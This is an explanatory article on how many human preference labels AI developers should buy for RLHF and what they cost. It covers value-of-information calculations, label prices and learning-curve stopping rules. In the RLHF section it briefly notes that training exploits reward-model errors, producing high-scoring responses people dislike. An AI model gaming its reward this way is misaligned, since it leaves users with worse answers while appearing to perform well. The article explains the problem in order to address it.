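# How Many Human Labels to Buy for AI Alignment, and Where to Spend Them

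## What a human label is and how its value is calculated

A human label is one person's recorded judgment of one output from an AI model. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to read the models' outputs and record these judgments. The companies use the labels to train a model further and to check whether it is good enough to release. Much of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, relies on such judgments.

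Labels cost money, so a developer deciding whether to buy another one needs to know what it is worth. That is harder to establish than its price, because a label helps only through what the developer does after seeing it. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has had a method for calculating the value of evidence since about 1960. The method compares the decision a buyer would make with the evidence to the one they would make without it.

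### Comparisons, reward models and RLHF

The most common label in alignment training is the comparison, in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. In many interfaces, the person also rates how much better it is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice because it has no midpoint. Trainers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. Other labels include grades (a score from 1 to 5 for a single response), the thumbs up or down that ordinary users click, and written corrections, which carry more detail but are more complicated to collect.

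Comparisons became the standard because most people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. However, a comparison only identifies the better of two responses, which may both be wrong or both be right. The model can still learn from the difference between them.

No one could compare every response a model will ever give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge a response. It assigns each response a score, r. The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

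P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 points to 88% and a lead of 3 points to 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the model already gave A an 88% chance and the person picks A, the two scores barely move. If the person picks B, training pushes the scores about seven times as hard. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every response would leave every prediction unchanged.

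The formula underestimates how often people make mistakes when the gap between two responses is wide, because it assumes their error rate keeps falling as the gap grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Its raters were contractors who compared pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Under that assumption, even an obviously better clip is chosen at most 95% of the time. Later models give each rater a separate reliability.

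Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts these pieces together in four steps:

1. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers that people have written.
2. The model writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and people compare them.
3. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons.
4. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more probable.

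In the last step, developers add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Without it, training tends to produce responses that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes and that people wouldn't like. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using the same Bradley-Terry formula.

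Developers often repeat this loop several times. According to Lambert, comparisons work best when the responses come from the current model or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own writing style. A label's usefulness therefore depends partly on when the developer buys it.

### The value of information

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) is the standard treatment of evidence as something to buy. It describes a decision as a set of possible actions, a set of possible states of the world with a probability for each, and a payoff for every action in every state. It distinguishes terminal analysis, in which the decision-maker already has the evidence and picks the action with the highest expected payoff, from preposterior analysis, in which the decision-maker works out whether to obtain evidence that doesn't exist yet.

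Planning a label budget is preposterior analysis. The planner lists the answers the label could give. For each answer, the planner updates the probabilities, finds the action that would then be best and notes its expected payoff. Averaging those payoffs, each weighted by the chance of its answer, gives the expected payoff of deciding with the label in hand. Subtracting the expected payoff of deciding now leaves the expected value of sample information:

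EVSI = (average over answers of the best expected payoff after each answer) − (best expected payoff now)

EVSI is never negative for someone deciding alone, since a decision-maker can ignore an answer that does not help.

The upper limit is the expected value of perfect information, the worth of learning the true state before acting:

EVPI = (average over states of the best payoff in each state) − (best expected payoff now)

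Ronald Howard, an American decision analyst, explained the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) in 1966 by imagining a clairvoyant. A company must bid for a contract without knowing its rival's bid. In the version on cur.at, the best blind bid brings an expected profit of 421.8, and the value of clairvoyance is the most the company should pay to learn the rival's bid first. Real evidence is never worth more than that, so EVPI is a quick test of whether a study is worth designing.

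What matters for the purchase is the difference between value and cost. Lecture slides from Linköping University call it the expected net gain of sampling and write it as a function of the number of observations, n:

ENGS(n) = EVSI(n) − cost(n)

Subtracting the cost of labels from their benefit requires measuring both in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director testing a new drug who measures both the benefit of the final choice and the cost of further trials in patients cured. For side effects that have no natural price, the director can ask how much higher the cure rate would have to be to make the drug worth adopting anyway. Buyers of alignment labels have to make a similarly awkward judgment about how many dollars a less deceptive or less flattering model is worth.

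### A worked example: switching to a new model

Suppose a company has a new model that is better than its current one with probability 0.6. Switching gains the company $100,000 if the new model is better and loses it $100,000 if the new model is worse. Keeping the current model gains and loses nothing.

Without further evidence the company should switch, because the expected payoff is 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $100,000 = $20,000. With perfect information it would switch only if the new model were better, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × $100,000 = $60,000. Perfect information is therefore worth $60,000 − $20,000 = $40,000. We can also calculate this value from the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call opportunity loss. A company that switches now has a 40% chance of being $100,000 worse off than if it had not switched, so its expected opportunity loss is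 0.4 × $100,000 = $40,000.

Suppose the company asks one rater who is right 70% of the time, whichever model is better. The rater answers "better" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. That answer raises the chance that the new model is better to 0.42 / 0.54, or 78%, and the company switches. The answer "worse" lowers the chance to 0.18 / 0.46, or 39%, and the company keeps its current model. Its expected payoff is (0.42 − 0.12) × $100,000 = $30,000, compared with $20,000 without asking, so the label is worth $10,000.

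A rater who is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here. If the rater answers "better", the probability rises from 60% to 69%, and the company switches, as it would have done anyway. If the rater answers "worse", the probability falls to exactly 50%, where switching and staying have the same expected payoff. Either answer changes the company's beliefs by nine or ten percentage points, but the expected payoff is still $20,000.

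Suppose the company starts with confidence p, of at least 50%, that switching is right, and a single rater is right with probability q. The rater's label is worth $100,000 × (q − p) if q is greater than p, and nothing otherwise. With a prior of 50%, the 60% rater whose label was worthless in the earlier example would provide a label worth $10,000. A planner who misjudges the starting probability can therefore get the value of a label badly wrong, even with a perfect estimate of rater accuracy.

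Several weak raters can have value together even when one alone has none. Three independent raters who are each right 60% of the time are together worth $4,800. The company changes its mind only if all three say the new model is worse. The probability that the new model is better and all three say "worse" is 0.0384, and the probability that it is worse and all three say so is 0.0864. The difference, 0.048, times $100,000 is $4,800. Two such raters are also worth $4,800, because a third vote can make the company indifferent but can't reverse its decision. The third rater therefore adds nothing without a fourth.

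The table gives the value of different numbers of 60% raters, with an invented price of $1,500 for each opinion.

| Independent 60% raters | Value of their labels | Added by the last rater | Net value at $1,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | −$1,500 |
| 2 | $4,800 | $4,800 | $1,800 |
| 3 | $4,800 | $0 | $300 |
| 4 | $8,256 | $3,456 | $2,256 |
| 5 | $8,256 | $0 | $756 |
| 6 | $11,021 | $2,765 | $2,021 |

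Four raters give the highest net value if the company must order them all at once, but it can do better by asking one at a time. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this the sequential mode of analysis, in which the result of one small experiment determines whether to run the next. If the first rater says "better", a second opinion cannot change the decision, so the company need not buy one. If the first says "worse", which happens 48% of the time, the company's estimate falls to 50% and a second 60% rater is worth $10,000. The first rater is valuable only for showing when a second would be useful. Asking in this order keeps the full $4,800 of value and requires 1.48 raters on average, for a net value of $2,580.

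### Why the first label can be worth nothing

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the pattern in this example is general. They gave conditions under which the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If more information is eventually worth something, its marginal value must then rise at some point. With most goods, buyers benefit most from the first unit and less from each one after.

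Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why weak evidence can have no value. When the number of actions is limited, each action is best over a range of beliefs. In the switching example, "switch" is best whenever the probability is above 50%, so evidence too weak to move a company from 60% to 50% cannot change its decision. Similarly, one label is worth nothing when the rater's accuracy is between 50% (a coin toss) and 60%, and each percentage point of accuracy above 60% adds $1,000 to its value.

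The theorem can also apply when the decision-maker can adjust an action by small degrees. A slight change in belief then leads to a slight change in action, but the old action was already close to the best, so the improvement is negligible at first. Radner and Stiglitz assumed a finite number of states of the world and of possible observations. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extend the result to problems with infinitely many of either. They also list the consequences for a market in information, where buyers skip small quantities and demand jumps when the price falls far enough. A small pilot purchase of labels can therefore show no benefit even where a larger purchase would pay for itself.

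The result fails if the decision-maker begins exactly on the border between two actions, where any evidence can change the choice. It also depends on how information is measured. Whitmeyer measures it by how far beliefs move on average and lets the buyer choose the most useful evidence of any given amount. The first unit then always has positive value, and no later unit is worth more than the first. In the switching example, suppose an audit finds nothing 99 times out of 100 and otherwise reveals for certain which model is better. It is worth 1% of $40,000, or $400. The audit supplies about 0.010 bits of information on average, compared with about 0.028 from the single 60% rater, but it is worth $400 more because its rare findings are strong enough to change the decision.

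Diminishing returns eventually set in for a wide class of problems. Chade and Schlee report a proof by Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith that the marginal value of independent observations eventually falls when there are finitely many states and actions. That value need not fall steadily before then. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions*, which builds on Radner and Stiglitz, finds repeated convexities at the points where new evidence changes the chosen action, much like the steps in the table. A planner who stops at the first label that adds nothing may therefore stop too early.

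### Why RLHF uses information gain instead

The switching example has two actions and one uncertain fact. RLHF has many more of both, and each action is an entire trained model. To calculate the exact value of one candidate comparison, a developer would suppose that the person picks response A, refit the reward model, retrain the language model and estimate how good the result is, then repeat the process for response B. Choosing the single best of 10,000 candidate comparisons would take 20,000 training runs. Developers also buy labels in batches, and a batch of 20 comparisons has more than a million possible patterns of answers, each of which would need its own training run.

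More computing power would not be enough to calculate a label's value. The payoff is the quality of the final model as people would truly judge it, which the developer cannot observe directly and therefore needs a reward model to estimate. The developer would have to average over many reward functions that fit the labels so far. A more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better language model, because training steers the language model toward whatever errors remain in the reward model. The new language model then writes different responses, which changes which labels are worth buying in the next round.

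*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a robot controller that computes the expected value of asking a person to choose between two actions, and asks only when that value passes a set threshold. The controller can do this because it is trained beforehand on a library of tasks and stores an estimate of how well each action would turn out under each task. A person's answer changes only the probabilities of the tasks, so the controller doesn't need retraining. In a driving simulation with five possible actions, it scored higher and asked fewer questions than a method that asked whenever its uncertainty was high.

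The speed comes from two approximations. Myers and colleagues assume that a robot unsure of its task can expect the weighted average of the values for each task, which is too optimistic when the tasks will later require different actions. They also assume that the robot will ask no more questions, which is too pessimistic. They argue that the two errors partly cancel, and their experiments provide some support for this. But the second assumption alone can lead to a bad decision. In the switching example, the first 60% rater would be valued at zero, so the company would never ask and would lose the $4,800 that a pair of raters is worth.

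Language models have no comparable library of ready-made alternatives. Christiano and colleagues named the expected value of information as the ideal rule for choosing questions and used a cruder measure of uncertainty in its place. Most later work has done likewise, and the usual substitute is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward model. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write it as a difference between two entropies, entropy being a measure of uncertainty in bits:

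information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if a given reward model is true)

A developer can estimate both terms without retraining a language model, by training a handful of reward models on the same labels and comparing their predictions. Suppose they all give two near-identical responses a 50% chance each. The uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, the maximum, but it would still be 1 bit if the developer knew which reward model was right, so the information gain is zero. Now suppose half the reward models give response A a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%. The total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but under any one reward model it would be only 0.47 bits. The information gain is the difference, 0.53 bits, because the label would help show which half is right.

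How well information gain substitutes for a label's dollar value depends on the decision. In a variant of the switching example, the company sets a dial between 0 and 1, where 1 is right if the new model is better and 0 is right if it is worse. The company loses $100,000 times the square of its error. The best setting is the probability that the new model is better, so every shift in belief improves the setting a little. The 60% rater is now worth $923 and the 70% rater $3,710, a ratio of about 4.0. Their information gains are 0.028 and 0.114 bits, a ratio of about 4.1, so information gain ranks the raters correctly and is almost proportional to their value. In the original all-or-nothing decision, the 60% rater was worth nothing and the 70% rater $10,000.

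Under the objective that Liu and colleagues set out for training a language model, the ideal model's probability of giving each response changes smoothly with that response's reward, so a small correction to the reward model produces a small correction in behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of using information gain to choose training labels.

The defence weakens when some corrections matter much more than others, because information gain doesn't measure how much is at stake. Suppose a developer is evenly split on a matter of style worth $100 either way. A 70% rater would supply 0.119 bits on that question, slightly more than the 0.114 bits the same rater supplies on the $100,000 switch. The style question therefore ranks first by information gain but last by value, because its label is worth $20 and the label on the switch is worth $10,000. Similarly, when reward models disagree about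 responses that the current language model would almost never write, a label settles the disagreement but barely changes the trained model.

Shin and colleagues found an extreme case of this in standard test problems for learning from recorded data. In many of them, training with zeros or a constant in place of the true reward produced behaviour at least as good as training on the true reward did. In such a problem, labels could make a reward model much more accurate without improving the final behaviour at all.

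In a release decision, the company usually either ships the new model or keeps the old one. Information gain is least reliable for this kind of choice. It is also least needed, because the decision often depends on one or two uncertain quantities and the company can calculate the value of a label directly.

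## What a usable human label costs

The price of $1,500 an opinion in the switching example was invented. Real prices range from about ten cents for a quick comparison to hundreds of dollars for a task that takes a specialist several hours. They are hard to compare because some are per comparison and others per hour, and some are what a client pays while others are what the worker receives.

### Prices per comparison

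*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that in 2023 a comparison cost about $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from an AI rater. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI rater supplies the comparisons that people supply in RLHF. The human price is based on Google Cloud's rates for text classification, which were $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit. Each comparison required reading a Reddit post and two summaries of it, which averaged 304 words in total, so it cost 304 / 50 × $0.11 = $0.67.

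Someone who reads 240 words a minute would finish in 76 seconds, which works out to about $32 an hour. The price of a label covers one quick reading by a non-specialist. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of training raters, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up an AI rater. Their human figure is also the list price of a labelling service sold by Google, which employed the researchers.

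*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a Tencent study, reports a cost of ¥6.3 (about $0.90) per pair with three annotators judging each pair, or roughly $0.30 per judgment. Comparing all nine responses to a prompt with one another takes 36 pairs, which would cost ¥227 at that price, but the reported total is about ¥150. An AI rater handled the same prompt for ¥0.32, so human labels cost either 470 or 710 times as much, depending on which total is used, compared with about 12 times in the Google estimate. Much of the gap probably comes from Tencent's choice of AI rater, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far cheaper than GPT-4. Its basic ratings matched those of human checkers on only 59% of sampled pairs, excluding ties.

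*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labels from trained annotators cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The AI company Skywork used fewer than 20 annotators, who spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. They could consult search engines and chatbots, and AI models checked many of the factual pairs in advance, which saved them time.

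These prices may not apply to other developers. Paying $0.70 for five minutes of work comes to $8.40 an hour, and at $50 an hour the same judgment would cost $4.17. Some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay. If they produced a fifth of the labels (a made-up figure for illustration) and the estimate divides total wages by all the labels, paid and unpaid, then each paid label cost 25% more than the estimate.

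### Hourly pay for professionals

Developers now also hire lawyers, doctors and scientists by the hour to grade answers in their own fields. AITraining.jobs, a site that collects listings from the platforms that recruit them, gives the widest view of their pay. On 5 December 2026, its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with a typical range of $35 to $150. Its *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $60 for coding work. The listings on its *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert* page offered $40 to $70 for a role evaluating prompts and responses, which is close to ordinary comparison work.

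The choice of platform can affect pay as much as the profession does. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives median hourly rates for medicine and nursing that range from $37 at one platform to $180 at another, and for law from $20 to $141. Some of this variation reflects hiring in different countries, but even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

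The highest rates get the most attention. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, lists $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) points out that such listings don't establish how common the specialist work is or how steadily contractors can get paid hours.

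EconoTimes also cites a reported average of $110 an hour at Mercor, a startup that supplies professionals to AI developers. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each a day, or a little over an hour's work at the reported average, so most would be working part-time.

Several of these figures come from businesses with an interest in them. Mercor benefits if clients think it is large and workers think it pays well. Platforms write their listings to attract applicants, and AITraining.jobs may earn a commission when a reader signs up through its links. The figures are best read as offers, which may differ from what people earn.

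The table converts the hourly rates into pay per five-minute judgment. It also includes rubric writing, which means listing the criteria for grading answers to a particular prompt. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* listing offers $50 to $60 an hour for this work.

| Work | Published price | Date | Cost or pay per task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd comparison | $0.67 | 2023 | $0.67 | Lee and colleagues |
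| Comparison by three annotators | ¥6.3 | 2024 | About $0.30 per judgment | Li and colleagues |
| Comparison by a trained annotator | $0.10–$0.70 | 2025 | $0.10–$0.70 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
| Evaluating prompts and responses | $40–$70 an hour | December 2026 | $3.33–$5.83 for 5 minutes | AITraining.jobs |
| Evaluating code | $60 an hour | December 2026 | $5.00 for 5 minutes | AITraining.jobs |
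| Maths and science, US-open roles | $90 an hour | December 2026 | $7.50 for 5 minutes | AITraining.jobs |
| Medicine and nursing | $37–$180 an hour | December 2026 | $3.08–$15.00 for 5 minutes | AITraining.jobs |
| Law | $20–$141 an hour | December 2026 | $1.67–$11.75 for 5 minutes | AITraining.jobs |
| Writing questions, answers and grading materials | $50–$60 an hour | Undated | $200–$240 for 4 hours | Mercor |

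A developer who hires through a supplier pays more than these hourly rates, because the supplier keeps a margin. In July 2026, The Information reported on the financial documents of one supplier, Mercor, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. A Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), puts Mercor's gross margin at about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. About two thirds of its revenue goes to contractors.

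The client's hourly price is the worker's hourly pay divided by one minus the margin. At a 33% margin, the client pays $75 an hour for a worker who earns $50, and $134 for one who earns $90. Mercor forecasts a margin of 56% by 2030, which would raise the price for the $50 worker to $114, although it expects part of the increase in margin to come from a change in its mix of business.

### What an AI rating costs

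AI companies charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word. In the Google estimate, the AI rater read 830 tokens for each comparison and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. It judged every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, because a model may favour a response for its position. GPT-4 then cost $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written:

2 × (830 × $0.00003 + 61 × $0.00006) = $0.057

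A planner can put today's prices into the same formula. At invented prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the comparison costs less than half a cent. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict instead of 61, the cost rises to about 4 cents. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, so the price of a rating may not fall as much as token prices do.

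Repeated ratings raise the cost. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had several models rate each pair more than once and combined the results. When they tested this panel itself as a judge, they could not afford many repeats with expensive models such as OpenAI's o3.

One budgeting guide uses planning assumptions of $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples and $0.01 for an automatic check. At these prices, the guide's example exceeds its $50,000 budget. Half the money buys 50,000 human labels. The other half is meant to buy 500,000 AI labels and several million automatic checks, but the AI labels alone cost $25,000, and three million checks would cost another $30,000.

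### From price to cost per usable label

Developers rarely use every label they buy, and often pay several people to judge the same item. The cost per usable label takes both into account:

cost per usable label = (p × m + t + q + a) / k

Here p is the price of one judgment and m is the number of judgments per item. Per item, training raters costs t, checking quality costs q, and managing the project costs a. The developer keeps a share k of the items. If several people judge an item, their majority verdict counts as one usable label.

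Suppose a developer orders 10,000 crowd comparisons at the 2023 price of $0.67. All the other inputs are invented:

- Three people judge each pair, for 30,000 × $0.67 = $20,100.
- Training 40 raters for three hours each at $20 an hour costs $2,400.
- Hidden test questions with known answers, which reveal careless raters, add 3,000 judgments and $2,010.
- A project manager spends 100 hours at $60 an hour, for $6,000.
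- The developer discards 15% of the pairs because the prompt was faulty or the responses were too close to call.

The 8,500 usable labels cost $30,510 in total, or $3.59 each, more than five times the list price. Having three people judge each pair raises the cost per pair from $0.67 to $2.01, overheads bring it to $3.05, and discarded pairs account for the rest. If clearer instructions let the developer keep 95% of the pairs instead of 85%, each usable label would cost $0.38 less, slightly more than halving the management bill would save.

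AI ratings have overheads too. Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours at $100 an hour setting up the rater, and the developer checks it against 500 of the $3.59 human labels. In this hypothetical case, the overheads come to $5,795. Including the $0.06 price per rating, 10,000 AI labels would cost $0.64 each, more than ten times the quoted price, while a million would cost about $0.07 each.

Expert rubrics cost far more. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who do this work, describes a Mercor project in which several hundred contributors wrote example prompts and ideal answers. They then wrote detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

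Suppose a developer orders 200 such tasks from mathematicians and scientists. The $90 hourly rate and the 33% margin are published figures, though from different sources, and the rest are invented:

- An expert spends four hours on each task, for $360 in pay, and the client pays $537.
- A second expert spends an hour reviewing it, which costs the client $134.
- Training 25 experts for three hours each costs $10,075, or $50 per task.
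- The developer's own staff spend 150 hours managing the project at $80 an hour, or $60 per task.
- The developer keeps 80% of the tasks.

A usable rubric costs about $980, calculated as ($537 + $134 + $50 + $60) / 0.8. With civil rights attorneys at $400 an hour, the same calculation gives about $4,100.

A rubric can be good value even at these prices, because an AI rater can apply it to any number of responses to the same prompt. A $980 rubric costs $98 per response if the developer uses it to grade ten responses and $0.98 if it grades 1,000, plus the price of each AI rating.

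### Delay and labels that go out of date

Waiting for labels can cost more than paying the annotators. Skywork's annotators produced about 2,500 labels a week, and at that pace the 10,000 crowd comparisons would take four weeks. If each week of waiting costs the developer $20,000 in idle staff and reserved computers (an invented figure), the delay adds $80,000, or $9.41 per usable label, which brings the total to $13.00 per usable label. The delay costs much less if the team has other work to do meanwhile. More raters would shorten the wait but would also need training. Li and colleagues list shorter labelling cycles alongside lower cost as an advantage of AI ratings.

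Changing the instructions can make earlier labels useless. Suppose the developer in the crowd example changes its policy on medical advice after raters have judged 4,000 of the pairs, and a third of the usable labels from that batch no longer apply. The developer loses 1,133 labels it has already paid for, which raises the cost of each remaining usable label from $3.59 to $4.14, not counting replacements.

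Cancelling a project also wastes the training. One writer told 凤凰网 that her Mercor project paused two days after she started and that a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. In the rubric example, cancelling after the training but before the first task would cost the developer $10,075 and produce no rubrics.

Even when the instructions stay the same, labels lose value as training changes the language model's responses. The reward model becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale". An AI rater can avoid this by scoring each new response during training, which people could not do fast enough. With human labels, the developer has to wait for new comparisons each round. At Skywork's pace, three rounds of 10,000 comparisons each would take twelve weeks.

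## How many labels to buy when each adds less

A few opinions were enough to settle the switching example, but training a reward model takes thousands of labels, and each one usually adds less than the one before. A learning curve plots a model's performance against the number of labels in its training data. A developer that can estimate this curve and knows what each usable label costs should keep buying labels until the expected gain from the next one equals that cost.

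### Where to stop

The rule is older than RLHF. *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) adds a fixed price for each label to the cost of the final model's expected errors, and looks for the number of labels that makes the total smallest. For a chatbot, the more natural measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline model's. The example below uses a curve with which Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, extrapolated the results of an experiment at Google DeepMind:

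w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the trained model ties with the baseline, and b determines how fast the remaining losses shrink. If b is 0.2, each doubling of the labels removes 13% of the losses, and halving the losses takes 32 times as many labels.

As an invented example, suppose a = 1,000, b = 0.2, and a usable label costs c = $2. The company values one unit of win rate, the full range from 0% to 100%, at V = $1,000,000, so each percentage point is worth $10,000.

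The company wants to make V × w(n) − c × n as large as possible. One more label raises the win rate by the slope of the curve:

w′(n) = 0.5 × b × a^b × n^(−(1+b))

Setting V × w′(n) equal to c and solving for n gives the best number of labels:

n* = (V × b × a^b / 2c)^(1/(1+b))

In the example, a^b is 3.98, the quantity in the first brackets is about 199,000, and n* is about 26,000. Those labels cost $52,100 and bring the win rate to 74%. One more label is worth $14.50 after the first 5,000, $2 after 26,000, and 40 cents after 100,000.

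Buying moderately more or fewer labels than the best number does little harm, because the labels near that number are worth roughly what they cost. With 26,000 labels, the company is $187,400 better off than if it had kept the baseline. Buying half as many would reduce that gain by $12,700, and buying twice as many would reduce it by $18,400.

The rule can mislead at the start of the curve. Under this formula, a model trained on fewer than 1,000 labels performs worse than the baseline, so the company would keep the baseline and the labels would be worth nothing, like the first 60% rater's opinion in the switching example. A buyer therefore has to check the value of the whole purchase as well as that of the next label. At $2 a label, the purchase pays for itself only if V is above about $59,700.

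### How price and informativeness change the bill

If the price falls to $1, the best number of labels rises to about 46,000, but total spending falls to $46,400. If instead the price stays at $2 and labels become ten times as informative, so that 100 provide as much information as 1,000 did before (a = 100), the best number falls to about 17,700. The table adds other cases, including the $3.59 cost per usable label from the crowd example.

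| Case | Best number of labels | Spending | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1,000, V = $1 million, $2 a label | 26,000 | $52,100 | 74.0% |
| Price rises to $3.59 | 16,000 | $57,400 | 71.3% |
| Price falls to $1 | 46,400 | $46,400 | 76.8% |
| Labels ten times as informative | 17,700 | $35,500 | 82.3% |
| V rises to $2 million | 46,400 | $92,800 | 76.8% |
| Labels ten times as informative and V rises to $2 million | 31,600 | $63,200 | 84.2% |

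Multiplying both sides of the stopping condition by n explains why spending falls:

c × n* = V × b × (1 − w(n*))

When the company buys the best number of labels, it spends a fixed fraction, b, of the dollar value of the remaining losses on them. In the original case, the model still loses on 26% of prompts. Those losses are worth $260,500, and the company spends 20% of that on labels. Cheaper or more informative labels leave the model with fewer losses, so the company spends less.

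A higher V can easily reverse these results. A 15% increase would cancel the fall in spending from the price cut, and a 58% increase would bring the number of labels back to 26,000 after the tenfold gain in informativeness. V may well rise as models become more capable, because companies give them work where a bad response does more damage.

Cheaper labels also make new projects worthwhile. For a project with a V of $40,000, a company would buy no labels at $2 each but about 3,200 at $1 each. A company with enough small projects could spend more in total after a price cut. Retraining more often also raises total spending, since going from two rounds a year to three adds far more than an 11% saving removes.

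Whether cheaper labels save money on a given project also depends on how quickly real curves flatten. If the win rate rose with the logarithm of n, each doubling of n would add the same number of percentage points, and the company would spend the same total at any price. If it rose with the square root of n, halving the price would lead the company to buy four times as many labels and spend twice as much.

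### What measured curves look like

In early measurements, reward model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of human labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained seven sizes of reward model on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling added about 1.1 percentage points to accuracy. At $2 a label, going from 8,000 to 16,000 labels would cost $16,000, and going from 32,000 to 64,000 would cost $64,000 for about the same improvement.

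Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a formula in which accuracy on helpfulness comparisons rises by 0.015 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the dataset size. That is about one percentage point per doubling if the logarithm is natural. The researchers couldn't find a simple formula for the summary comparisons, on which small and large models behaved very differently. The reward models in Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) were still improving when the developers had used all the human comparisons they had collected.

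Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the question more systematically, using simulated labels. Instead of people, a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on different amounts of this data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the models did hardly better than chance. Beyond that, they all improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. Larger models needed nearly as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass this threshold, although the researchers note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

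They also tested whether the small datasets failed only because training was too short. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the final result, while a single pass through four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A developer below the threshold therefore can't make up for too few labels with more computing.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Does RLHF Scale?*. They trained language models with more than 200,000 prompts and found that scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly and then levelled off. The gain from RLHF also shrank from 4.4% to 1.9% as the language model grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters.

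Neither result is good evidence that human labels stop helping. A reward model, not people, scored the responses to the extra prompts. The larger language models all trained against the same reward model, so the experiment did not test whether new labels would have helped. A reward model did improve when Hou and colleagues gave it more training data on mathematics. New questions helped more than additional solutions to the same questions, which suggests spreading a label budget over many prompts.

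The most direct evidence on how the benefit of more labels diminishes comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026). In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model. They then measured how much the true reward improved when the trained reward model picked the best of many responses. The improvement followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which flattens slightly faster than the logarithm. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to about 10,300 comparisons gives half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000.

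Aouad and colleagues derive this shape from a simple model that treats the quality of each possible response as a random draw from a bell curve. Comparisons can identify good responses only among those compared, and the quality of the best of m draws rises roughly with the square root of the logarithm of m. Having ten times as many candidates therefore makes the best one only a little better.

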